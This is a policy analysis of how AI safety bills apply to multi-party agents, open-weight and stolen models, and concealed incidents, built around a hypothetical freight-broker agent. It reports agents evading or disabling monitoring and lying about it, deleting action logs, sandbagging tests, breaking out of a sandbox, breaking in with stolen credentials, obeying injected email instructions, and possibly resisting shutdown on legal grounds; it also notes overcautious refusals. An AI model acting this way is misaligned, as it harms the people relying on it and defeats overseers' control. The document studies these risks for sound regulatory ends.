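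A drafter should place each duty on the party that can carry it out. Larkfield would stop Heron and tell Tolland why. Tolland would pass the warning to its customers and supply a single control that ends every process Drover started and cancels every credential it created. The broker would use the control and contact its bank and carriers. The Kill Switch Act already covers part of this chain by requiring the company to notify each operator or user "to the extent practicable" after an emergency order. But Larkfield may know only Tolland and not its customers, so the bill should require each recipient to pass the notice on. It should also require notice of a voluntary safety shutdown.

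Contracts could secure some human control. Bhargava told TechTarget that companies are already asking suppliers for the means to intervene. A large bank could insist on this, but a small broker probably couldn't, and the carriers that received false messages have no contract with Tolland. These gaps are the argument for a statutory minimum, at least for builders.

### Whether the Kill Switch Act covers Drover

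The Kill Switch Act's broad definition of an AI system includes artificial intelligence itself and any system, software, hardware or tool that "operates autonomously" by using it. Drover and the agents it starts fit this definition. The bill takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute, which describes a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Tolland would have only a weak argument that the twelve agents fall outside the statute's definition because they got their objectives from Drover and not from a human. The definition depends on what a system can do, and any of the agents could have taken its objective from the broker.

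Drover must also meet the bill's $100 million computing threshold. Tolland spent almost nothing on computing, but Heron is above the threshold and is part of Drover. The argument for counting Heron's computing is therefore stronger for Drover than for Finch, which only learned from Heron's answers.

Even if Drover is a covered technology, Tolland has no duty because it earns far less than $500 million. A software company that earned $600 million from agents built on Heron would have a duty, which is consistent with Bhargava's view that the bill targets developers and the first companies to build systems on their models. That company could not stop inference on Larkfield's chips, but it could stop its agents from sending requests, suspend customers and end the agents' processes. The fourth capability, to "shut down" the technology, is vague for a model but has an obvious meaning for an agent.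 The department's rule could define shutting down an agent to include ending the programs it started and withdrawing the credentials it uses.

### Whose goal the agent pursues

One ground for an emergency order is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal not "intended by the developer or operator". This wording is clear enough when one company is both developer and operator. When the two are separate companies, it could mean either that neither intended the goal or that at least one didn't.

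| What happens | Loss of control if neither intended it? | Loss of control if either did not intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| A carrier's email contains hidden instructions, and Drover sends its author the broker's client list | Yes | Yes |
| The broker tells Drover to break into a rival's booking system, and it does | No | Yes |
| Heron's training makes Drover refuse an illegal cargo that the broker wants moved | No | Arguably |
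| Drover books a lorry from Leeds to Rotterdam, as asked | No | Arguably, since Larkfield had no such goal |

The "neither" reading is more natural English. It also avoids treating an ordinary booking, or a refusal that Larkfield deliberately trained, as an emergency. But under this reading, the definition does not cover harm that an operator intends.

The bill's other main ground has the same flaw. It covers conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. If the broker used Drover to attack a port's control systems and 20 people died, an operator would have intended the conduct, so the Secretary could issue an emergency order only if the technology had also hidden something or someone had interfered with a shutdown. Larkfield could still suspend the broker but would not be required to.

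A regulator's one reply would rely on the bill's examples of loss of control, which include technology that acts against the instructions of "such developer or operator" in a high-stakes setting. Larkfield's terms forbid hacking, so an agent that hacks for the broker acts against Larkfield's instructions. But the examples illustrate the general definition, and a court might refuse to let an example cover a goal that the definition leaves out.

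Whether there has been a loss of control can also depend on who counts as the developer. Suppose Drover's builder, Tolland, secretly designs it to favour carriers that pay Tolland commission. Neither Larkfield nor the broker intended this, so it looks like a loss of control, even though Drover is doing what Tolland wanted. If the covered technology is Drover rather than Heron, Tolland becomes the developer and this no longer looks like a loss of control. The US House of Representatives text defines neither "developer" nor "operator".

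A better definition would refer to limits instead of goals. Loss of control could mean that a system takes a serious action outside the limits set by either its developer or its operator. This gives sensible answers for all four cases in the table, counting the data leak and the break-in but not the refusal or the booking. Limits are also easier to prove than goals, because companies can write them down in advance and compare them with the logs. An instruction such as "get the lowest price, whatever it takes" leaves a lot of room to argue about what the broker intended. Deaths and major damage should be a separate ground that applies regardless of intent, since a reckless operator and a careless developer might set no relevant limit.

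### Which agent acted

Suppose a carrier complains that someone sent it a message impersonating one of its regular customers. Deciding whom to suspend and who is liable requires working out which agent sent the message.

The number of agents depends on whether one counts models (Heron and Finch), running programs (thirteen) or tasks (one), and each count leads to a different remedy. Suspending Heron would cut off thousands of uninvolved customers, while ending only the program that sent the message would leave twelve others with the same instructions. The task is usually the right unit for a shutdown, but the companies can shut down a whole task only if every agent carries a label linking it to the broker's original request.

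The law article *How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links every action to a responsible human or company. "Thick" identity identifies each agent as a distinct, lasting unit with stable goals, so that the law can influence its behaviour directly when the people behind it can't fully control it.

Thin identity is the more urgent of the two and the easier to require. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. The identity should be tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, with a record of whom the agent is acting for. If the twelve agents had such identities, the carrier could trace the message to the broker within minutes. IMDA admits that current systems struggle when agents serve several people or start agents of their own, as happened here.

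Identity checks can also lead to the wrong person. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials that belonged to others, so an investigator who had only the login records would trace the break-in to the victims. The checks also don't make an agent without an identity any easier to trace. A carrier could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but only if it could tell agents from people, and it would lose business from legitimate customers whose software was out of date.

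For thick identity, the article proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own but AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. The article predicts that agents controlling an A-corp's resources would share control only with agents that have the same goals, since others might waste the resources. Over time, each A-corp would act as a single unit that responds to fines and lawsuits.

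This argument depends on agents having fairly stable goals and wanting to keep resources to pursue them. Drover's agents exist for five days and pursue the goal the broker typed on Monday. An owner could also give an A-corp too little money to pay for the harm it caused, as people already do with shell companies. An entity designed for AI agents to run fits awkwardly with laws meant to keep people in control, although a regulator could freeze its bank account. Ordinary liability may be enough for now. Bhargava says that some states already refuse to let a company blame the AI, and expects more to do the same. If the broker and Tolland have to pay for any harm the thirteen agents do, a court doesn't need to decide which agent caused it.

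The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill, takes a more modest approach to identification. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 9 September 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it and revoking its access, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do. NIST would have a year to write them, and they would be voluntary for most organisations, Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents.

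The most useful part for the broker would be a continuous inventory, which could reveal the twelve agents on Monday instead of at the end of the month. It would have to include servers that an agent rents as well as machines in the broker's office. But each organisation would see only its own systems, and the bill, as its sponsor describes it, would not require anyone to stop an agent. The broker could also ignore the standards. Federal purchasing might still affect the broker indirectly, since Tolland would probably build one version of Drover for all its customers if it wanted government contracts. Companies that sell network security and internet identity services, including Palo Alto Networks and GoDaddy, support the bill. They would profit from it, which is a reason to watch how NIST writes the standards but not to reject them.

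A bigger drawback is the delay, since NIST's deadline would be June 2028 if the bill lapses in January and a new version passes in June 2027. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) has outlined another approach, the AI AGENT Act. Under it, the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents, and an agent would have to show websites that it has valid authorisation. The carrier could then check an agent before accepting its booking. Unlike the Stop Rogue AI Act, the AI AGENT Act would give builders a reason to register, because registered agents would get guaranteed access to certain large online platforms.

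### Training agents to obey the law

All these measures rely on people to notice a problem and step in. Developers could also train agents to refuse illegal acts. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law, particularly in high-stakes settings such as government. Older proposals required programmers to translate legal rules into code. Current models can read statutes and apply them to new facts, so developers can train them to follow a much broader set of laws.

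The approach is attractive for agents built and run by several parties because the model is involved in every decision. Larkfield can't check each of the broker's instructions, and by the time a regulator learns of an attack, the damage may be done. An agent that refuses to impersonate another broker prevents the harm before anyone needs to intervene. This would also help when the operator intends the harm, which is the case the Kill Switch Act handles worst.

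But the law is often unclear, and a shipment from Leeds to Rotterdam comes under English, Dutch and EU rules. An overcautious agent would refuse lawful work, and a developer would in effect decide disputed legal questions for all its customers. Limiting the duty to serious and well-settled offences, such as fraud, violence and breaking into computers, would avoid most of these problems.

Dividing a task among agents is a harder problem. One agent might collect carriers' names, another write invoices and a third send them. Each step can look lawful to the agent that takes it, even if the whole is fraudulent. Agents would have to share enough about the task to recognise the fraud, and an operator planning one would try to stop them from sharing it. The operator could also give the suspicious steps to a model without the training. Even if the eleven agents on Heron had refused to impersonate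 anyone, the twelfth might still have done so using Finch.

Training an agent to follow the law could make it harder to shut down. Suppose Larkfield orders Drover to stop, and Drover concludes that stopping would break the broker's contracts with its customers. If Drover was trained to put legal obligations first, it might keep running. A law that requires such training should state that an agent may never resist a stop command because of its own reading of the law. Where stopping could endanger someone, the builder should design in advance a safe way to halt the agent, and people should decide whether to use it.

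## Reaching open-weight, stolen and foreign-held models

Open-weight, stolen and foreign-held models are each beyond the reach of a different part of the law. A developer can lose control of a model by publishing its weights or letting someone steal them. If a model runs abroad, a government may be unable to control it even when the company running it could quickly switch it off.

| What happens | What still works | What fails |
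|---|---|---|
| Larkfield publishes Heron's weights | Larkfield can stop its own service and take down its download page | The shutdown capability, because other people run the remaining copies |
| A thief copies the weights | Larkfield can report the theft and stop its own copies | The emergency order, because officials don't know whom to send it to |
| A foreign company runs its own model abroad | The company can stop the model | Enforcement, because the company can ignore the order |

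These cases can overlap. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is both open-weight and foreign, and one of its predecessors has helped train an American model.

### Who can stop Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, according to Interconnected, a technology newsletter. K3 was close to the best American models of the time. It scored 88.3 on one test of using command-line tools, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Moonshot's model page, *Kimi K3*.

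Moonshot AI's licence for the Kimi K3 weights lets anyone copy, change, run and sell the model. A company with revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling others access to K3. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally. The licence doesn't forbid users from removing safeguards, or require them to stop using K3 if Moonshot finds it dangerous. It does require them to obey applicable laws, so a user who ignored a lawful order to stop would also breach the licence.

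Moonshot paused new subscriptions after the launch because it was short of computing power, and other companies now sell access to its models. One is the American firm Databricks, whose terms forbid customers to build competing models with Kimi. Moonshot can stop K3 on its own servers and may have some power over large hosts through their contracts, but it has no practical way to stop a company or university that runs K3 on its own machines.

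### The Kill Switch Act and a published model

The AI Kill Switch Act, still a House bill, might not cover K3, because its threshold is $100 million worth of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). At the earlier illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that much computing is worth about $28 million. Moonshot's experiments and abandoned runs would add to the total if the department counted them, but they would have to use more than twice as much computing as the final run for K3 to reach the threshold.

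The bill also requires $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Moonshot earned far less than that in 2025, since TechNode (2026) reported in February that one new model had brought in more in 20 days than the company had earned in all of 2025. Its 2026 revenue could be close to $500 million. Curry (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* that the company's annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had reached $300 million by July. Figures from Sacra, which tracks private companies, imply annualised revenue of about $1 billion in August and a target of $2 billion by December. If the rate stayed at $1 billion, Moonshot would earn about $417 million from August to December. If it rose steadily to $2 billion, Moonshot would earn about $625 million. That could meet the revenue condition for 2027 if revenue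 from all of Moonshot's models counts.

A company must also offer the technology through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Moonshot does this, but a developer that only publishes weights probably doesn't, because it transfers files and operates nothing afterwards. Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous models, and only the one that also sold a hosted version would have any duties.

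Suppose K3 met every condition and the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered Moonshot to stop it. The bill requires a company to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could mean only the copies Moonshot runs or K3 wherever it runs. No publisher could comply with the broader reading, so under it the bill would in effect ban the publication of covered models, with penalties of up to $2 million a day.

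The narrow reading is more plausible, because Congress would probably be explicit about such a ban. The sponsors' case for the bill also supports this reading. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The sponsors should still settle the question in the text, since a developer unsure what the bill covers might abandon a harmless release or go ahead with a dangerous one.

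The bill instructs the department to consider how weights are made available when it updates the definitions, which could close part of the gap. The department could define every large commercial host of a published model as a covered company, regardless of what the host earns from that model. Databricks would then need to be able to stop the Kimi models on its own servers, which it can do.

But this power extends only to the definitions. The department could not use it to add duties, such as tests before publication, to the four shutdown capabilities and the incident reports. Extending the definitions to cover a website that only stores the files would achieve little, because such a site has no inference to stop. The exemption for academic and non-commercial use would still protect a university's copy. The department need only "consider" the matter, and if it favoured open weights, it could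 narrow the law instead.

### How much hardware a copy needs

If running K3 required an enormous data centre, the government could control its copies through the few companies that own such data centres. The size of K3's weights is a rough indication of whether it does.

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which Moonshot stores at about four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, the weights need about 1.4 terabytes. The files on Hugging Face take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), partly because the format adds an 8-bit scaling number for every 32 weights, or about 0.09 terabytes in total.

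To run K3 quickly, a computer has to hold these files in the fast memory of its AI chips. Nvidia's H100, a common chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the files would fill 20 H100s. A host would probably use three servers with eight chips each, to leave room for users' conversations. Dell's model catalogue lists a Dell server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips as compatible with K3, and eight of those chips hold more than 2 terabytes in total.

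One copy of K3 therefore fits on a single modern server, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is too much for most individuals but affordable for a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group. K3 can also run slowly on cheaper equipment, because it uses only 104 billion of its weights, or about 52 gigabytes, at each step, and the rest can stay in ordinary memory until they are needed.

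Derivative models can be much smaller, as the table shows with two invented examples.

| Model | Weights | Memory at four bits each | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | One server with eight B300 chips, or three with eight H100s each |
| Medium-sized derivative | 300 billion | 150 gigabytes | Three H100 chips |
| Small derivative | 30 billion | 15 gigabytes | One gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes |

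A small model trained on K3's answers would lack some of K3's general ability but might keep much of its skill at one narrow task. Developers often make derivatives. According to Fortune (2026), the American start-up Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the training data for its own model, Inkling, and the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build an agent. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

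Data centres are therefore a useful point of control over services with many users, which need many servers, and over the training of a successor to K3. They offer little control over a single copy of K3 and none over a derivative that runs on a desktop computer.

### The dispute over open weights

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a government that wants to stop a dangerous model from spreading has to act before publication. In July 2026 the industry argued over whether governments should do so. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both sell mostly hosted models, and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).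 Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories.

The letter concedes that developers can't control model weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and repair flaws in a model they can inspect. Closed models can also fail in ways outsiders don't see, and relying on a few of them means one failure affects many users.

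Hugging Face's experience in July is the best evidence for this side. After OpenAI's agents broke in, its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first sent the records to hosted models, but the safeguards on those models blocked the requests because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the staff did not have to send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

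Supporters can also point to the three weeks in June and July when an American export order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable. A business running an open-weight model on its own servers could have kept using it. The Next Web noted Anthropic's argument at the time that the capability was widely available elsewhere, and concluded that a restriction removes a capability only from people who follow the rules.

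In Anthropic's reply to the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that an open-weight model is very difficult to safeguard or monitor, and that its developer can't withdraw it after release. This matters most where attack is easier than defence. A software company can often repair a flaw within days, but producing and distributing a vaccine takes years, so giving attackers and defenders the same biological knowledge could help attackers much more. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

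Hugging Face's case is strong evidence for having a model like GLM-5.2 available to run locally. Hosted providers could fix the refusals by vetting investigators in advance, but investigators would still have to send them confidential data. The case does not show that it would be safe to publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

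The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the July breach did not involve open weights, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks hosted models are safe. But once OpenAI realised what its agents had done, it could find and stop every copy of the prototype, even if that took several days. It could not have done so if thousands of strangers had held the weights.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Anthropic sells access to models that compete with free ones. David Sacks and other critics say that rules on open weights could become regulatory capture, protecting the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). An exemption for less capable models, which Amodei supports, would reduce that danger. Neither side wants a ban. They differ mainly on whether a developer should have to show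 that a very capable model is safe to publish, or a government should have to show that it isn't.

### Safeguards and conditions before release

Publishing a model's weights weakens some safeguards more than others. Filters that block dangerous requests and staff who watch for misuse cover only copies running on the developer's servers, not downloaded ones. Refusals trained into the weights come with the download, but researchers have repeatedly removed them from open-weight models with a little further training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, because the model then has no hidden ability to unlock. A user could still teach it the missing material, but this would take more effort than removing refusals.

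Some Chinese developers have begun to limit their models' dangerous abilities before release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model and Moonshot reduced those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI considers removing offensive cyber material from training a good balance of cost and effectiveness. Amodei says that research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules may also make open weights safer.

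K3 itself seems to have had little protection to remove. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, researchers found that it lacked cybersecurity safeguards. It broke out of the test environment but did not try to break into other companies' websites. Attackers already use open-weight models. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

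The FRONTIER Act, also still a bill, treats publishing the weights of a model above its threshold as a "substantial modification". The developer would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks before or at the time of release. This would inform the public but give officials little time to react. The Secretary of Commerce could block the release with an emergency order, but only if the release presented an imminent catastrophic risk and the Secretary knew about it in time.

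A law could require developers to give notice 30 days before publishing a model's weights, and to include test results from a version with its refusals removed. Some users will remove the refusals, so tests of the intact model would understate the risk. During the 30 days, the developer could offer a hosted version, as Moonshot did for 11 days, and withdraw it if something went wrong. It could also warn organisations about flaws in their systems, as Z.ai did before publishing GLM-5.3.

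These conditions have drawbacks. A month is a long delay in a field where companies release new models every few weeks, and testing is expensive for a university. If the test is unclear, officials may prefer to refuse, because they would be blamed for an attack but not for blocking a useful model. A law could reduce this bias by allowing publication after the 30 days unless officials identify a specific dangerous ability. Capability thresholds could exempt most models, including nearly everything a small laboratory trains.

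### Duties on hosts and repositories

Once a model's weights are published, the companies that sell access to it are the easiest to regulate, because they know which model they run and can shut it down. K3's licence could give regulators a list of the large hosts, since each needs a contract with Moonshot. Interconnected argues that these contracts also make Moonshot easier for the United States to regulate. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, doubts that courts would let the government prohibit people from merely using downloaded weights, because a download may count as exempt information. A commercial contract looks much more like a transaction the government can block.

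A law could require developers of covered open-weight models to put a safety clause in such contracts. If Larkfield found Heron to be dangerous, it would notify Heron's hosts, and they would have to stop the model within a set time. Larkfield could, however, misuse the clause to cut off competitors that sell Heron more cheaply. A regulator should therefore confirm each notice within a few days, and the hosts should be free to restart the model if the regulator doesn't.

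A repository such as Hugging Face can remove a file quickly, but this only slows the spread of new copies. K3's licence lets anyone republish the model, so removing the original page would not stop someone posting it elsewhere. A takedown duty is still worth having in the first hours after a release, when few people have the files. A duty to check every downloader's identity would be much harder to justify, because it would burden thousands of researchers and fail as soon as one verified user shared a copy.

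General cloud providers should have a narrower duty. Quayside, the company that rented servers to the freight agent, can't tell which model its machines run. It could search customers' storage for known files, but this would be intrusive, and even a slight change to the weights would defeat an exact match. A more reasonable rule would require Quayside to shut down a customer's machines when it receives an order naming that customer.

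### Orders and rules that follow derivative models

The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent a developer from avoiding an emergency order by altering its model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it applies to any model made by changing the original's weights, including by further training, compression or merging with another model. It also applies to models trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, but only if they are developed after the order.

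The list of people an order binds is much shorter. It includes the developer, its affiliates and their successors, and anyone who knows about the order and "acts in concert or participation with" them. Suppose the Secretary issues an order against Heron after Larkfield has published it.

| Who has the model | Would the order bind them? |
|---|---|
| A cloud company that sells Heron under a contract with Larkfield | Probably, once it knows about the order |
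| A repository that distributes Heron for Larkfield | Probably, once it knows about the order |
| A university that changed its own downloaded copy | Probably not, because it acts independently |
| Pellworth, which had already trained Finch on Heron's answers | No, because Finch came before the order |

The order covers the university's altered model but not the university itself. The US House of Representatives text might let the Secretary issue a separate order against the university as a frontier developer, because the text counts the original training run towards a modified model's total. But a frontier developer must have trained a model "using" more than 10²⁶ operations, and the university used only the small amount needed for its changes. A court would have to decide whether the original run counts as the university's own.

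The bill could instead bind anyone who offers a named model or its derivatives to others, once they have received notice and had a short time to comply. This would include the university if it published its version. Binding everyone who runs a copy privately would be harder to enforce and more intrusive, so a drafter might do so only for the most dangerous models.

The rule on outputs should be drafted more carefully. People publish huge amounts of AI-written text, and a developer that collects training data from the web may not know which model wrote it. The bill also doesn't define "substantial part". It would be fairer to cover only developers that deliberately collected a model's answers to train on, though deliberate collection can be hard to prove. White House adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of building K3 by copying an American model through distillation, according to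 Fortune (2026). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot denies K3's improvements came from distillation.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts the developers of most open-weight models from supplying technical documents to regulators and to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a model must have a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution, and must not have systemic risk. If training K3 took about as many operations as the largest Chinese runs (2 × 10²⁵), the Act would presume that it has systemic risk, and Moonshot would have the full duties on the EU market. K3 might also not qualify because its licence restricts large hosts.

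Someone who modifies a model can become its provider under the AI Act. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 generally set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $9 million at $2 per chip-hour. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, so a person who published a version of K3 with its refusals removed would not become a provider.

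The high threshold is useful because it spares the many small developers who adapt models for medicine, translation or local languages. A drafter could keep it for most duties and add a narrow rule based on what a change does. Anyone who publishes a version of a covered model after deliberately removing its safeguards would have to identify themselves to the repository and take the version down if a regulator orders it. Anonymous users would ignore the rule, but the repository could then remove their versions for breaking it.

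### Stolen weights

The Kill Switch Act treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. It doesn't list theft by people, so if a thief copied Heron, Larkfield would not have to report it unless something else on the list also happened. The FRONTIER Act does cover theft by people, because it counts any unauthorised access to a model's weights as an incident that the developer must report. It also requires a large developer's safety framework to cover how the developer protects unpublished weights.

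Reporting the theft promptly helps because the thief still needs somewhere to run the model. The government could warn cloud providers and repositories, and Larkfield could tell them how to recognise Heron from its files or characteristic answers. But a thief who owns one suitable server doesn't need a cloud provider or repository, and changing the weights can make the model harder to recognise. Preventing the theft is therefore much more valuable than trying to recover the model afterwards.

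The size of the files makes theft easier to prevent. If Heron were as large as K3 at four bits per weight, a thief would have to copy 1.12 × 10¹³ bits, which would take about three hours at one gigabit per second. If Larkfield limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to 10 megabits per second, copying them would take 13 days, giving its security staff a much better chance to notice. The machines that answer customers mostly send out text, so a low limit need not slow the service much.

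A limit on traffic doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, and a small derivative model of 15 gigabytes would take only about three and a half hours to transfer at the same restricted speed. A law should therefore require developers to control physical access and limit how many people and agents can read the weights. The same duties should apply to any cloud company that stores a copy, because a thief will look for the least protected copy.

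### Foreign developers and export controls

The Kill Switch Act's definition of a covered company isn't limited to American companies, and the act allows the department to investigate abroad where the law permits. An order to Moonshot, in Beijing, would still depend on the company's cooperation. The United States could press Moonshot through its American customers and hosts, but they are also the ones who would lose the service. A practical rule would require American hosts to be able to stop any covered model they offer, wherever its developer is based. This would cover K3 on Databricks' servers whether or not Moonshot cooperated.

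Export controls are meant to work earlier, by limiting who can obtain weights or the computing power to train them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). A company would have needed a licence to send such a model to one foreign customer, but not to publish its weights for everyone. The exclusion for weaker closed models made more sense, because restricting their export does little when people can already download a better model. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

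China is considering the opposite approach. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of advanced models, including their weights. The rule would cover any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. Foreigners could still use such models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. A temporary duty to register exports is already in force, though its scope is unsettled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

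K3 is above the 2 trillion threshold, but the draft doesn't cover weights that are already public. A successor of the same size would need a licence, so Beijing could decide whether the rest of the world gets the weights or only a hosted service. The licensing requirement would keep more models on servers where they can be stopped, but only by a Chinese company under Chinese law. It also gives developers a reason to publish before the rule is final, or to build models just below 2 trillion weights. Beijing has not ruled out open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for theirs in October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

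The United States has instead restricted access to computing power. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres must check who owns their customers, and chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

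The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 24 chips per copy, a Chinese company could run 31 copies of K3 without reaching it. The rule therefore targets training and very large services. It could delay K3's successors considerably, since Moonshot relies heavily on data centres abroad. A person familiar with the company told VOA that the gap between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if Moonshot lost all access to those data centres.

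The delay might give defenders time to prepare, but it could also push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips, which the United States has less control over. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, the United States will have fewer ways to slow the next large Chinese model, and the safeguards on a published version will depend mainly on its developer and Beijing.

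## Setting triggers and reports when activity may be concealed

A company can report only what it knows, so an incident that should trigger a report or an emergency order leads to neither if nobody notices it. People sometimes miss an incident by accident. In other cases, a model, its developer or a user hides the incident, and the evidence that could reveal it depends on who hid it.

### Hiding by a model, a developer or a user

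Suppose three things happen in the same month. Heron 2, which Larkfield's engineers use internally, deletes part of the record of its own actions. Larkfield's managers learn from a test that Heron 2 can break into hospital networks but leave this out of a risk summary for the state. The freight broker uses Drover to copy a rival's client list but tells Larkfield it is doing routine price research.

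| Who hides something | What they hide | Who could discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 | An action, from Larkfield | Larkfield, from logs that Heron 2 can't change; the owner of any system it damaged |
| Larkfield | An ability, from the state | An auditor who reads the test results; an employee who saw them |
| The broker | A purpose, from Larkfield | Larkfield, from the account's requests; the rival; the broker's own staff |

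A developer could also hide the existence of a whole model. Outsiders might then have to rely only on records of computing use, such as a cloud company's invoices or a data centre's electricity bills.

Evidence that works against one of them may be useless against another. Larkfield's logs are good evidence of what Heron 2 did, but Larkfield can edit them, so they are poor evidence of its own conduct.

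### The clauses word by word

Four texts have a clause on concealment or deception by a model. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) is in force in California. The Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) are House bills. The AI Incident Reporting Act would apply to models that the Secretary of Commerce designates as a significant risk to national security or public safety. Its sponsor, the Republican Nathaniel Moran, also sponsors the Kill Switch Act. The table treats SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act together because their clauses are almost identical.

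| | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Conceals "a capability, intention, or action" | Uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert controls or monitoring | Shows behaviour "expressing" an attempt to evade oversight, deceive, or get around safeguards |
| Whom or what it deceives | A "monitoring or shutdown mechanism" | The developer | "Evaluators or operators" |
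| Further condition | None | The behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | None |
| Tests it leaves out | All structured testing | Evaluations designed to elicit the deception | The same, but only if the model is not in production and the behaviour doesn't indicate how it would act there |

The Kill Switch Act's clause looks the broadest because it requires neither harm nor added risk, but including the word "capability" adds little to its reach. A model would hide an ability mainly during a test of that ability, and the bill excludes structured testing. If Heron 2 deliberately did badly on a hacking test, Larkfield would probably have nothing to report under the bill. SB 53 could cover the same behaviour because a hacking test isn't designed to elicit deception. But Larkfield would have to report it only if it concluded that the faked result raised the risk of a catastrophe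 on the scale SB 53 requires, and it would have strong reasons to conclude otherwise.

Events from 2026 are useful tests of the wording. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

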